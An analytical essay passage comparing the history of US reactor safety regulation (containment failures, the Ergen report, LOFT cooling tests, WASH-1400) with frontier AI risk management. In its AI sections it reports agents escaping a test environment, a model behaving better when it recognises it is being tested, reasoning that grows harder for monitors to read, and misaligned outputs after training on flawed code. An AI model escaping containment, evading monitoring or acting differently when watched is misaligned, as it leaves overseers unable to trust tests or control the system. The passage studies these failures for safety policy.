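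Walker reports that manufacturers did not enlarge containments in proportion to the reactors, although larger buildings could have offset some of the extra heat. General Electric's boiling-water plants had small containments that relied on a pool of water to condense the steam from a broken pipe. The pool works well for a sudden burst of steam, but it warms up if nothing cools it, and decay heat continues for days. Beyea and von Hippel judge that a core melt would probably rupture a small containment and might rupture a large one.

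Hydrogen, like steam, can threaten the containment building. The tubes around the fuel are mostly zirconium, a metal that reacts rapidly with steam above about 1,100 °C and releases hydrogen. During the Three Mile Island accident, about half the zirconium in the core reacted, and the hydrogen burned, which raised the pressure in the building by about two atmospheres. The building withstood it, but Beyea and von Hippel note that some other American containments would not have. The outcome at Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence that smaller or weaker buildings would hold.

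A molten core could also melt through the bottom of the pressure vessel and then the concrete floor beneath it, which a larger building would not have prevented. Engineers nicknamed this the China syndrome, after the idea that the fuel would keep melting through the earth towards China.

Once containment was no longer a dependable barrier, a large plant was more dangerous even if its core was no more likely to melt. Let $p$ be the chance per year that a core melts, and $q$ the chance that the building then fails. The chance of a large release is $pq$ per year. Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $q$ is 1 in 100, which makes $pq$ one in a million. If melting a larger core would almost certainly break the building, $q$ rises to about 1. A large release is then about a hundred times more likely unless the builders make melting a hundred times less likely. By the rule of three,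 proving a melt rate that low from experience would take about three million reactor-years without a melt.

### The dispute over Dresden 2

The warnings came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts who reviewed each reactor application for the AEC. In 1965 the committee considered Dresden 2, which at 715 MWe would be larger than any plant the AEC had licensed. It worried first about the pressure vessel. When the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its code for nuclear vessels in 1963, experts thought a gross rupture so unlikely that they designed no safeguards against one. Larger reactors needed vessels with thicker walls, and nobody was sure how years of radiation would affect the steel. C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the committee, warned in April 1965 that basic understanding had "not kept pace with advances in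 reactor design and size". A ruptured vessel would spill the cooling water, could disable the safety systems, and might send its bolts or even its lid through the containment wall.

David Okrent, a physicist on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, pressed General Electric's representatives on whether Dresden 2's containment could withstand a break in the reactor vessel. One of them conceded that it could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. The committee's members disagreed about how seriously to take the risk. As a compromise, they approved the reactor, because its site was far from large cities, and set out their concern in a letter to Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee's *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965) noted that designers of containments generally assumed a sudden large rupture to be "incredible". The members agreed that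 such a rupture was very unlikely, but they asked for better inspection of vessels and for designs that could limit the damage if one failed, because reactors were becoming larger, more numerous and closer to cities.

The AEC published the letter with its own statement attached, which it had never done before. Industry spokesmen were openly hostile. One asked whether the committee was "just thinking up things to protect against", and a spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed the risk of a massive failure was already zero.

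The AEC acted on half of the advice. In August 1967 its staff issued stricter criteria for making and inspecting vessels, and the engineers' society, which had objected, eventually adopted a number of them. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied that vessels had become much more reliable, but it saw less progress on designs that would protect the public if a vessel broke anyway. The AEC and the industry responded to the problem of melting fuel in the same way, working to make the accident less likely but doing little to limit its harm.

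### The meltdown problem and the Ergen report

In the summer of 1966 the committee had two more large plants to review. Dresden 3 would be a copy of Dresden 2, and one member predicted that the committee would "finally have a very easy time with a major power reactor". Indian Point 2, north of New York City, would be a 916 MWe plant, about three times as large as the one already on the site. In June, members asked what would happen to the containment at Dresden 3 if the core melted, and neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer.

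Both manufacturers responded mainly by promising better emergency cooling. General Electric added a system to flood the core. Westinghouse, which was to build Indian Point 2, also offered a "core catcher", a water-cooled structure under the vessel to catch and solidify molten fuel. Westinghouse did not consider it a proven safeguard.

The committee decided to approve both plants and to write to Seaborg again. Its draft letter called for more reliable emergency cooling and for reactors that could withstand a melted core even if that cooling failed, with both at an advanced stage within two years. This time the members showed the draft to the AEC's head of regulation before sending it. At a meeting on 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter because they feared it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public". Seaborg offered to set up a task force instead.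 Some members objected that they had agreed to the two plants on condition that the letter was sent, but the committee agreed to withhold it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards kept a milder request in its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program*, dated 12 October 1966. At the top of a long list of research topics, the committee asked for a vigorous study of how large masses of molten fuel behave and for designs that could cope if emergency cooling failed. The AEC issued the construction permit for Dresden 3 two days later.

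William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the twelve-member task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned that this membership might make the final report too optimistic. The AEC had asked for a report in about two months but waited a year for it. Ergen and a minority of members thought that many of the conclusions were judgements rather than facts, and they considered a dissenting statement until the others agreed to revisions.

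The report appeared in October 1967. Walker calls it a milestone because it was the first public admission from an official source that an accident could breach the containment. The task force found that if the largest cooling pipe broke completely and the emergency cooling then failed, the core would probably melt and the fuel would probably penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days. Members said nobody knew enough to be sure the containment would hold. They concluded that utilities could rely on existing types of emergency cooling to prevent melting, and they recommended only "a small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a melted core.

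The advisory committee was disappointed because it had wanted design changes, and it told Seaborg in February 1968 that the report offered few. The AEC's regulatory staff also thought the task force was too confident about emergency cooling, which nobody had yet tested in a real accident. The AEC published the report with as little publicity as possible. The press release did not mention the findings, and the AEC withdrew the report's official number, which made copies harder to obtain.

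### Relying on prevention

After 1967 the AEC continued to license large reactors on the understanding that emergency cooling would stop their cores from melting. There was a reasonable case for this. Manufacturers could improve emergency cooling immediately, while designing a building that could hold a large molten core might take years of basic research, and the task force was not sure it could be done. Experts also thought a meltdown very unlikely, and the AEC had never waited to answer every safety question before licensing a plant. The staff also refused to allow reactors closer to big cities than Indian Point, and it asked the owners of older plants, some of which had almost no emergency cooling, to study whether their systems were adequate.

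The policy was weak because it let the original question lapse. The AEC paid for a little research on better containments but, according to Beyea and von Hippel, phased it out as it certified one plant after another as safe. In 1972 Steven Hanauer, a senior member of the staff, proposed that the AEC discourage the small containments that relied on pools or ice to condense steam. Joseph Hendrie, a deputy director who later became chairman of the NRC, replied that the idea was attractive in some ways. But he feared that reversing an accepted policy "could well be the end of nuclear power", since it would cast doubt on plants already running, and he foresaw "more turmoil than I can stand". His memo contains no argument that the containments were safe. By 1972 the AEC had licensed so many plants with them that it could no longer judge the design on its merits alone.

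### Inability as a barrier in AI

The closest counterpart to containment in AI is a model's own lack of ability. The developer of a weak model can tolerate imperfect safeguards because a user who gets past them gains little from a model that cannot, for example, break into a well-defended network. Similarly, the operator of a small reactor could tolerate a cooling failure because the containment building would hold. As models become more capable, this protection disappears, even if the developer's other safeguards work as well as before. Refusals, request filters and other such safeguards then have to prevent misuse by themselves. For AI, $p$ is the chance that someone defeats the safeguards and $q$ the chance that serious harm follows. It is harder to estimate $p$ for AI than for a cooling failure, because attackers look for weak points and can try again after each failure.

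To know when a model's inability to cause harm no longer protects people, a developer has to measure what the model can do, and some tests have a limited range. If a model succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than those tasks, and METR can give only a lower limit. For example, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

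The working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is about two and a half times that limit, so the figure's reliability depends on any longer tasks METR has added since. METR can keep adding longer tasks, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a limit four times the current one in about seven months. Measuring how long a skilled person needs for each task also becomes slow and expensive when the tasks take several weeks.

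A test that runs out of range is like a pressure gauge with its needle at the end of the dial. It does no harm by itself, but it no longer shows how high the pressure is. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of deception or unapproved plans. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less readable than that of its earlier models. The cause may be a change in training rather than the model's size, but either way the company can monitor its most capable system less well.

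### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have tried to decide in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one above it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyberattacks, as a precaution. On 1 September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first at the Critical level.

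OpenAI had already changed its plans by then. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out the unreleased model reaching the Critical level, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described two further delays that followed a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment. For two weeks, it paused the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

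OpenAI then began releasing Astra to the public on 3 September, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

The AEC made a similar choice. It learned that a barrier no longer held, strengthened its means of prevention, kept the most dangerous combinations out of reach, and continued. Restricting a powerful model to a few testers is like putting a large reactor far from a city: the hazard is the same, but fewer people are exposed to it. In 1965 and 1966, the advisory committee held that a design could be acceptable at a remote site and unacceptable near a large population. But restricting a model protects the public only as long as the company keeps the restriction, and the company can widen access in a day, whereas a reactor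 stays where it is. OpenAI has said it plans to expand access to Astra and loosen the cyber safeguards for some users.

OpenAI did better than the AEC in two respects. It set the threshold before any of its models reached it. The AEC had never said what it would do if containment proved inadequate, so it had to improvise under pressure from a boom in orders. OpenAI also announced the problem within weeks, while the AEC persuaded its advisers to withhold a letter. But the AEC had an independent committee that could press manufacturers for answers before a plant received a permit, whereas OpenAI itself set the threshold, determined that Astra had crossed it, and decided which safeguards were sufficient.

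A company can also rewrite such a rule. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on published plans for improving safeguards and on regular risk reports.

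The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones can overtake it, and the world may be no safer. The AEC was under similar pressure, since every new requirement raised the price of nuclear power relative to coal. But the AEC could have delayed all manufacturers at once, so that none gained from another's caution. No AI company has that power over its rivals. The argument therefore explains why Anthropic might not want to pause alone, but it also implies that voluntary thresholds are weakest when competition is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Hendrie's memo shows that a regulator can face the same difficulty, since the AEC also found it too disruptive to act on a safety concern once enough plants depended on ignoring it.

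Anthropic can still pause without a pledge to do so. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. The loss of the pledge matters mainly to outsiders, who can no longer tell in advance what would make the company stop.

### Calculation and testing

The parallel is weakest in how people find out that a barrier has failed. In 1966, an engineer could calculate from only the core's power, the building's volume and strength, and the physics of steam that containment could not be trusted, even for a plant that had not been built. Nobody knew how a large mass of molten fuel would behave on a concrete floor, so the Ergen task force said only that it could not be sure. But the pressure problem was clear, and manufacturers could not resolve it by disputing the advisers' judgement.

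AI developers have no such calculation. OpenAI can judge whether a model can attack a power grid only by testing the finished model or an early version, after spending most of the money. The tests are also better at showing that an ability exists than that it does not. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may be incapable, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI was therefore reasonable to say "cannot rule out" about Astra. This was much like the task force's finding about containment, and in both cases experts acted on a possibility they could not exclude.

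Developers can also err on the side of caution when applying thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without establishing that it was, and a developer may overstate a model's abilities because alarming abilities are also impressive. Reactor manufacturers had no reason to exaggerate decay heat, and anyone could check it using the plant's published figures. To check OpenAI's judgement of Astra, an outsider would need access to the model with its safeguards switched off, which only OpenAI can grant.

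## Predicting behaviour at an untried scale: reactor physics and learned models

After 1967 the safety of large American reactors depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested in a real accident. No utility would break a main pipe in a commercial plant to test it, so engineers had to use equations, computers and small-scale models to predict what would happen after such a break in reactors that had not yet been built.

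### Calculating an accident that had never happened

In design-basis analysis, engineers choose the worst accident they consider credible and require the plant to survive it. For light water reactors they chose a complete break in the largest pipe that feeds water to the core, with water escaping from both ends. They left out accidents they did not consider credible, such as the burst pressure vessel that had worried the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

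Next they calculate how the accident would unfold. A computer program divides the pipes, vessel and core into a chain of imaginary boxes and applies three laws to each. Conservation of mass means the amount of water in a box changes by the inflow minus the outflow. Conservation of momentum means the water speeds up or slows down according to pressure, gravity and friction. Conservation of energy means the water's heat changes by what the flow carries in and out and what the fuel adds. The program calculates these changes over a fraction of a second, updates every box, and repeats. Its most important result is the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel pellets, because hot cladding swells, turns brittle and can shatter.

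The energy law alone shows why emergency water has to arrive quickly:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P(t) - Q(t)$$

Here $T$ is the average temperature of the core, $C$ is the heat needed to warm it by 1 °C, $P$ is the decay heat produced per second, and $Q$ is the heat the water carries away per second. A 3,200 MWt core with about 100 tonnes of fuel needs roughly 40 megajoules to warm by 1 °C. If a pipe break leaves the core dry, $Q$ is close to zero, and decay heat warms the core from 300 °C to 1,260 °C in about ten minutes. The real time would be shorter, because the middle of each pellet is already much hotter than its surface when the pipe breaks, and some fuel rods produce far more heat than the average.

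The three laws do not determine how fast a boiling mixture of steam and water rushes out of a broken pipe, or how well steam cools hot metal. Engineers measured these in separate experiments and fitted formulas to the results. Since a fitted formula can be wrong outside the range of the experiments, they added pessimistic assumptions. Walker describes how the Atomic Energy Commission's staff assumed that the pipe broke completely, that no emergency water reached the core while the original water was escaping, and that all the fuel rods became equally hot. If the real plant does better than every assumption, the calculated temperature is an upper limit even when the calculation is imprecise.

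Finally, engineers check the programs against experiments on small rigs. Edson Case, who directed the AEC's work on reactor standards, accepted in 1967 that data from existing plants could be extrapolated to larger ones, but asked "how much confidence can one place in these extrapolations". Manufacturers had fewer doubts. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on the subject, thought the AEC spent too much effort on accidents that would hardly ever happen, and said that pipes do not break in two in an instant. He was probably right about pipes, but assuming an instant break was still useful, because a system that could handle one should also have handled a slower break.

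### The semiscale tests

The AEC planned to check all this with a real reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). According to Idaho National Laboratory, the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, began the $19.4 million programme in 1963. Phillips was to build a 50 MWt reactor, instrument it, run it, and then remove the cooling water. The laboratory says the test was expected in the winter of 1968, but that the project ran into trouble at once, when manufacturers of commercial reactors proposed using a zirconium alloy for their cladding.

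The schedule then slipped by a decade. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of LOFT from watching an accident run its course to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign virtually halted construction for two years. Walker also blames poor management at Phillips, strict quality standards and tight budgets. The AEC's highest priority was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, and the agency's spending on light water research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The government's budget office asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. By early 1970 the AEC expected the main LOFT experiments in late 1974.

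While they waited, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a much smaller rig called semiscale. In four tests in November and December 1970, they heated a simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and pumped in emergency water. The escaping water left high-pressure steam in the vessel, which blocked the emergency water. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core, and the laboratory reported "little or no cooling".

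The rig differed from a power reactor in ways that made this result more likely. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial plant, and its water circulated through a single loop of pipe, while a plant has two to four. In a plant, water blocked by steam in one loop might have reached the core through another. One scientist who worked on the tests felt fairly sure that emergency systems could flood a real core but admitted that nobody could say by what margin.

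These differences are a good defence of the reactors but not of the calculations. Engineers knew the rig's size and layout, so a sound method would have predicted that it would lose its water. Theirs had not, which gave them reason to doubt its predictions for a plant. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found problems with fuel rods at about this time. Manufacturers held that cladding would survive as long as the core stayed below 1,480 °C, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 1,370 °C and after thirty-five minutes at about 1,070 °C. In some cases it also swelled by more than 100 per cent, although the industry's experiments had suggested a limit of 60 per cent. Swollen rods could block the flow of water.

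### Secrecy and the cooling hearings

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the advisory committee in March 1971 that his staff could no longer be sure of testifying that the cooling systems in several plants awaiting permits or licences were adequate. He asked a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of that committee, for a paper within a month. Hanauer found that researchers had already dismantled the rig to build a better one, that nobody had money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve people doing the work in Idaho would lose their jobs within months.

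The AEC tried to keep the results to itself, and did not even tell Congress's Joint Committee until two of the committee's members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho. *The Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, three days before congressional hearings on licensing, the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for its task force, whose members disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. Walker judges that the AEC acted mainly for political reasons and damaged its own credibility.

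The rules themselves were a sensible response to tests that had surprised the engineers. They limited the cladding temperature after a pipe break to 2,300 °F (1,260 °C) and required manufacturers to make the pessimistic assumption that all emergency water arriving while the reactor was emptying would be lost, which was a quarter to a third of the total. Some utilities could comply only by running their plants below full power.

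The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, argued in July 1971 that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. Some Oak Ridge scientists did not share its alarm but doubted that the new temperature limit would keep cladding from becoming brittle under all conditions. In December the board considering a licence for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant one. The AEC held a single set of public hearings to avoid repeating the argument over every plant. They began in early 1972 and, according to Walker and Wellock, took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes, including lowering the temperature limit to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The hearings also exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts, which it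 had tried to conceal.

### What LOFT found

Engineers first ran LOFT's accident test with a nuclear core on 9 December 1978, ten years later than planned, when about seventy commercial reactors were already operating. *Time* magazine put the cost of the test at $10 million and repeated critics' complaint that nobody had given a core cooling system a real test in 27 years of atomic power. A second test followed at higher power on 12 May 1979. Leach and Linebarger (1979), two members of the Idaho team, reported the results in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*.

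| | December 1978 | May 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Core power | 24.9 MWt | 36.7 MWt |
| Hottest cladding measured | 516 °C | 641 °C |
| Time of peak after the break | 5.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time at which water first cooled the whole core again | 8.0 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

Both temperatures were far below the legal limit and also below the predictions. According to *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2*, peak readings from 24 sensors in the first test averaged 166 °C less than the program had calculated, and the analysts found several errors in their pretest work. The program had predicted the general movement of water through the system well, but it missed an event that dominated the test. Within seconds, water swept back through the core and cooled the fuel, long before the emergency system began to work.

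The cause was the flow out of the broken pipe. For the first few seconds, relatively cool water poured out quickly. When hotter water from the core reached the break, it began to boil there and the flow dropped sharply. The pumps were still pushing water into the vessel through the unbroken pipes, so more water was now entering than leaving, and the surplus went down the side of the vessel and up through the core. The team considered whether only the sensors had cooled, and not the cladding. They rejected this after comparing other measurements, but laboratories in Germany and Idaho kept checking.

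Leach and Linebarger describe how colleagues then adjusted the program's formula for flow through the break until it reproduced the first test. When they used the adjusted version to predict the second test, it came closer on peak temperature but again missed the early cooling. A formula fitted to one experiment may therefore match it for the wrong reasons. Still, the errors in peak temperature were on the safe side each time, as the pessimistic approach was meant to ensure.

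The team also ran the program for a full-sized commercial plant, and the results closely matched LOFT's measurements. They concluded that a large plant would cool itself in the same way and that the safety margin was larger than regulators had thought. That conclusion is plausible but weaker than it looks, because the team compared a calculation for a large reactor with measurements from a small one, and nobody has tested a large one.

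The programs did worse on small leaks. On 31 May 1979 the team simulated a valve stuck open, a test they had added after the Three Mile Island accident two months earlier. All the programs predicted the first phase accurately, but none predicted the pressure correctly after that. The team acknowledged that predictions for small leaks needed more work to become as good as those for large breaks, which everyone had concentrated on. This makes Rockwell's complaint about the AEC's priorities seem stronger than it did in 1968. LOFT continued until July 1985, when researchers ended a series of 38 accident scenarios by deliberately melting a bundle of fuel, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*.

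### Estimating the odds of a meltdown

Design-basis analysis gives a verdict on one chosen accident but does not say how often a core will melt. In 1972 the AEC commissioned an estimate from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team published the Reactor Safety Study, known by its number, WASH-1400, in October 1975. It is the founding example of probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the frequencies of all the sequences of events that could end in an accident. Each sequence has a frequency

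$$F = f_0 \, p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n$$

where $f_0$ is how often the first fault occurs per year and each $p$ is the chance that the next safeguard then fails. Engineers find each $p$ by tracing the failure back to the parts that could cause it, such as a valve or a power supply, for which they have records.

The method's accuracy depends on the list of sequences and the treatment of shared causes. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two backup pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail after a break once in 10 million years. If a common cause also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, this happens about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often. Such causes are easy to overlook. In March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry accidentally set fire to electrical cables with a candle and nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment.

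Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics thought the team had missed some paths to an accident and that the data did not support the executive summary. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the panel could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

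Half the core at Three Mile Island melted ten weeks later. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2.5 per cent if melts occurred once in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 39 per cent if they occurred once in 1,000. A single accident cannot establish a rate, and Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors of other designs, but the accident was about sixteen times more likely at the higher rate than at the lower one. Bevelacqua (2013), in *Nuclear Regulation in the United States and a Possible Framework*, counts it as a regulatory failure that the study did not identify this accident as likely. That is somewhat harsh on Rasmussen, whose team had ranked small leaks and routine upsets as greater risks than large pipe breaks. Regulators had that ranking for more than three years before the accident but still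 focused mainly on large pipes.

### What scaling laws predict

The smooth fall in average prediction error as models grow gives AI developers one forecast at least as reliable as a reactor program's. Researchers call this error the loss and calculate it as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that did come next. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and of its training data. In 2022 researchers at the AI company DeepMind fitted this one to the results of more than 400 models:

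$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of text fragments in the training data. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 411$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the error that remains however large the model becomes, because text is not perfectly predictable.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which means the model typically assigns the right fragment a probability of 14.4 per cent. If a developer multiplies both quantities by ten, training takes about a hundred times as much computation, the loss falls to 1.81, and the typical probability rises to 16.3 per cent. Such predictions can be accurate across very large increases in computation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models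 trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Reactor manufacturers in the 1960s extrapolated by a factor of about five.

However, a developer cannot tell from a gain from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent whether the new model can write a working computer program or help to make a weapon. This is partly because a model has to get every step of a task right to complete it. If a task has $k$ steps and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently, it completes the whole task with probability $p^k$. With 30 steps, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each finishes about 4 per cent of tasks. At 95 per cent it finishes 21 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 74 per cent. Smooth progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to do the whole task. Some researchers conclude that abilities are predictable if one measures the steps. They have a point,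 but a forecaster first has to know which steps make up a dangerous ability and how each improves as the loss falls, and no general theory provides either.

Forecasts of AI abilities have been both too low and too high. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, and the real figure was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists in AI put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. But when METR gave early-2025 AI tools to 16 experienced programmers, they expected to work 24 per cent faster and took 19 per cent longer. The peak temperatures predicted for LOFT were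 also wrong, but only in the harmless direction, as engineers had arranged in advance.

A model's behaviour is even harder to predict than its abilities. In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, for example recommending that AI enslave people. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, and those who looked found the real one very surprising. The problem did not show up in the training loss, because the model had learned what it was trained on.

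### Instruments inside the model

LOFT's engineers could attach thermometers to the fuel. The nearest equivalent in AI is interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a network to try to work out how it arrives at an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, the researchers could see that it selected the rhyme before beginning the line, and when they suppressed that word, the line ended differently. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of internal signals to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

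That example shows why a developer might want to look inside a model instead of asking it. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only a fraction of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could also take hours. Interpretability researchers are still working out which internal signals correspond to anything a safety limit could be set on, as temperature is in a reactor.

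Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified signals inside the model that appeared when it seemed to recognise an artificial situation. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A developer may therefore see better conduct in its tests than users will get. LOFT's engineers had a similar worry, that the sensors had cooled but the cladding had not. They could settle it with separate experiments on the sensors, whose behaviour did not depend on whether the situation was real.

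### Safety cases

Several AI companies now want to combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators formally introduced the idea in the nuclear industry in 1965. A typical AI safety case is an argument that a model lacks some dangerous ability, or that safeguards would catch it if it tried to do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has researched safety cases since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

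In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of a design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs when a model is finished and about to be released. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their development. A manufacturer could not persuade anyone that its planes were safe just by showing that they had not crashed in tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover decisions about training data, model design and the organisation that runs the system.

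They also criticise how some of the arguments are built. One published template bases its claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. A bad safety case can become what engineers call paper safety, a document written to confirm a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases distort thinking in this way and that developers should simply collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

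The reactor record supports their criticism of late testing, since utilities were running dozens of large plants before LOFT produced its first result with a nuclear core. Their remedy is harder to apply to AI than to engines. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate how much stronger it will be. AI developers can remove material about biological weapons from the training data and reasonably expect a less dangerous model, but the experiment with flawed code shows that a training decision can have effects far beyond its subject. Developers would have to test the finished model to learn the effects of most such decisions, so a safety case that covered the whole of development would still depend heavily on tests at the end.

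### How much better reactor theory was

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses nuclear reactors as an example of an engineering problem in which mistakes have severe consequences. A chain reaction feeds on itself and can run faster than people can respond. The margin between a working reactor and an explosion is narrow, and a reactor's behaviour becomes more complicated in abnormal conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect powerful AI to share these features. They also argue, as the website's essay on Fermi does, that AI developers lack the understanding reactor engineers had.

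Fermi's 1942 reactor shows how understanding the physics made a chain reaction controllable. A chain reaction grows if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. Physicists call this average $k$. Nearly all the neutrons appear at once, but about 0.65 per cent come seconds later, from the decay of split atoms. Fermi let $k$ rise to about 1.0006, where the reaction could not grow without the late neutrons. Its power therefore doubled only about every two minutes, which gave him ample time to stop it. Had $k$ passed about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons alone would have been enough for growth, and the power could have doubled in a fraction of a second. Fermi knew this threshold and how far below it he was, but no AI developer can name a comparable number for a model.

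Critics of the book have mostly attacked another step in its argument. The philosopher Will MacAskill, among others, replied that the book assumes a sudden leap in ability, after which nobody gets a second attempt. If abilities rise gradually, iterative deployment has a chance to work. This reply weakens the claim that a complete theory has to come first, though whether corrections would come in time depends on the pace.

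The history of emergency cooling supports the critics in one respect, because engineers learned much of what they knew about reactor accidents by trial and error, and AI developers learn much of what they know the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that physicists could calculate the chain reaction very well, but engineers were much less certain how boiling water would behave in a broken reactor. They fitted formulas to experiments, and the semiscale tests in 1970 and LOFT in 1978 both surprised them.

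Reactor engineers had a short list of quantities that mattered, which AI developers lack. If the cladding stayed below a certain temperature, the core would keep its shape and water could cool it. The engineers also knew how each assumption affected that temperature. Assuming more decay heat or less water raised it, so they could choose pessimistic values and be fairly confident that the actual temperature would be lower. To make similarly pessimistic assumptions about a model, a developer would have to know whether more training data or longer training made bad conduct more likely, and the answer can differ between kinds of conduct.

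Even so, this knowledge covered only the accidents that engineers had thought to calculate. It did not predict how metal would age in hot water over many years, and in the 1970s utilities found corrosion and cracks in tubes and pipes that designers had expected to last the life of the plant. It also did not predict what operators would do. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced its flow to a trickle.

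## How failures show themselves and reach those who could learn from them

An industry can learn from a failure only if somebody recognises what went wrong and warns the people who could prevent a repeat. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water while the reactor was losing cooling water through an open valve, and they did not recognise the mistake in time. Operators at another American plant had made almost the same mistake eighteen months earlier. Some people had understood that earlier failure, but their warning had not got through.

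### What the operators could see

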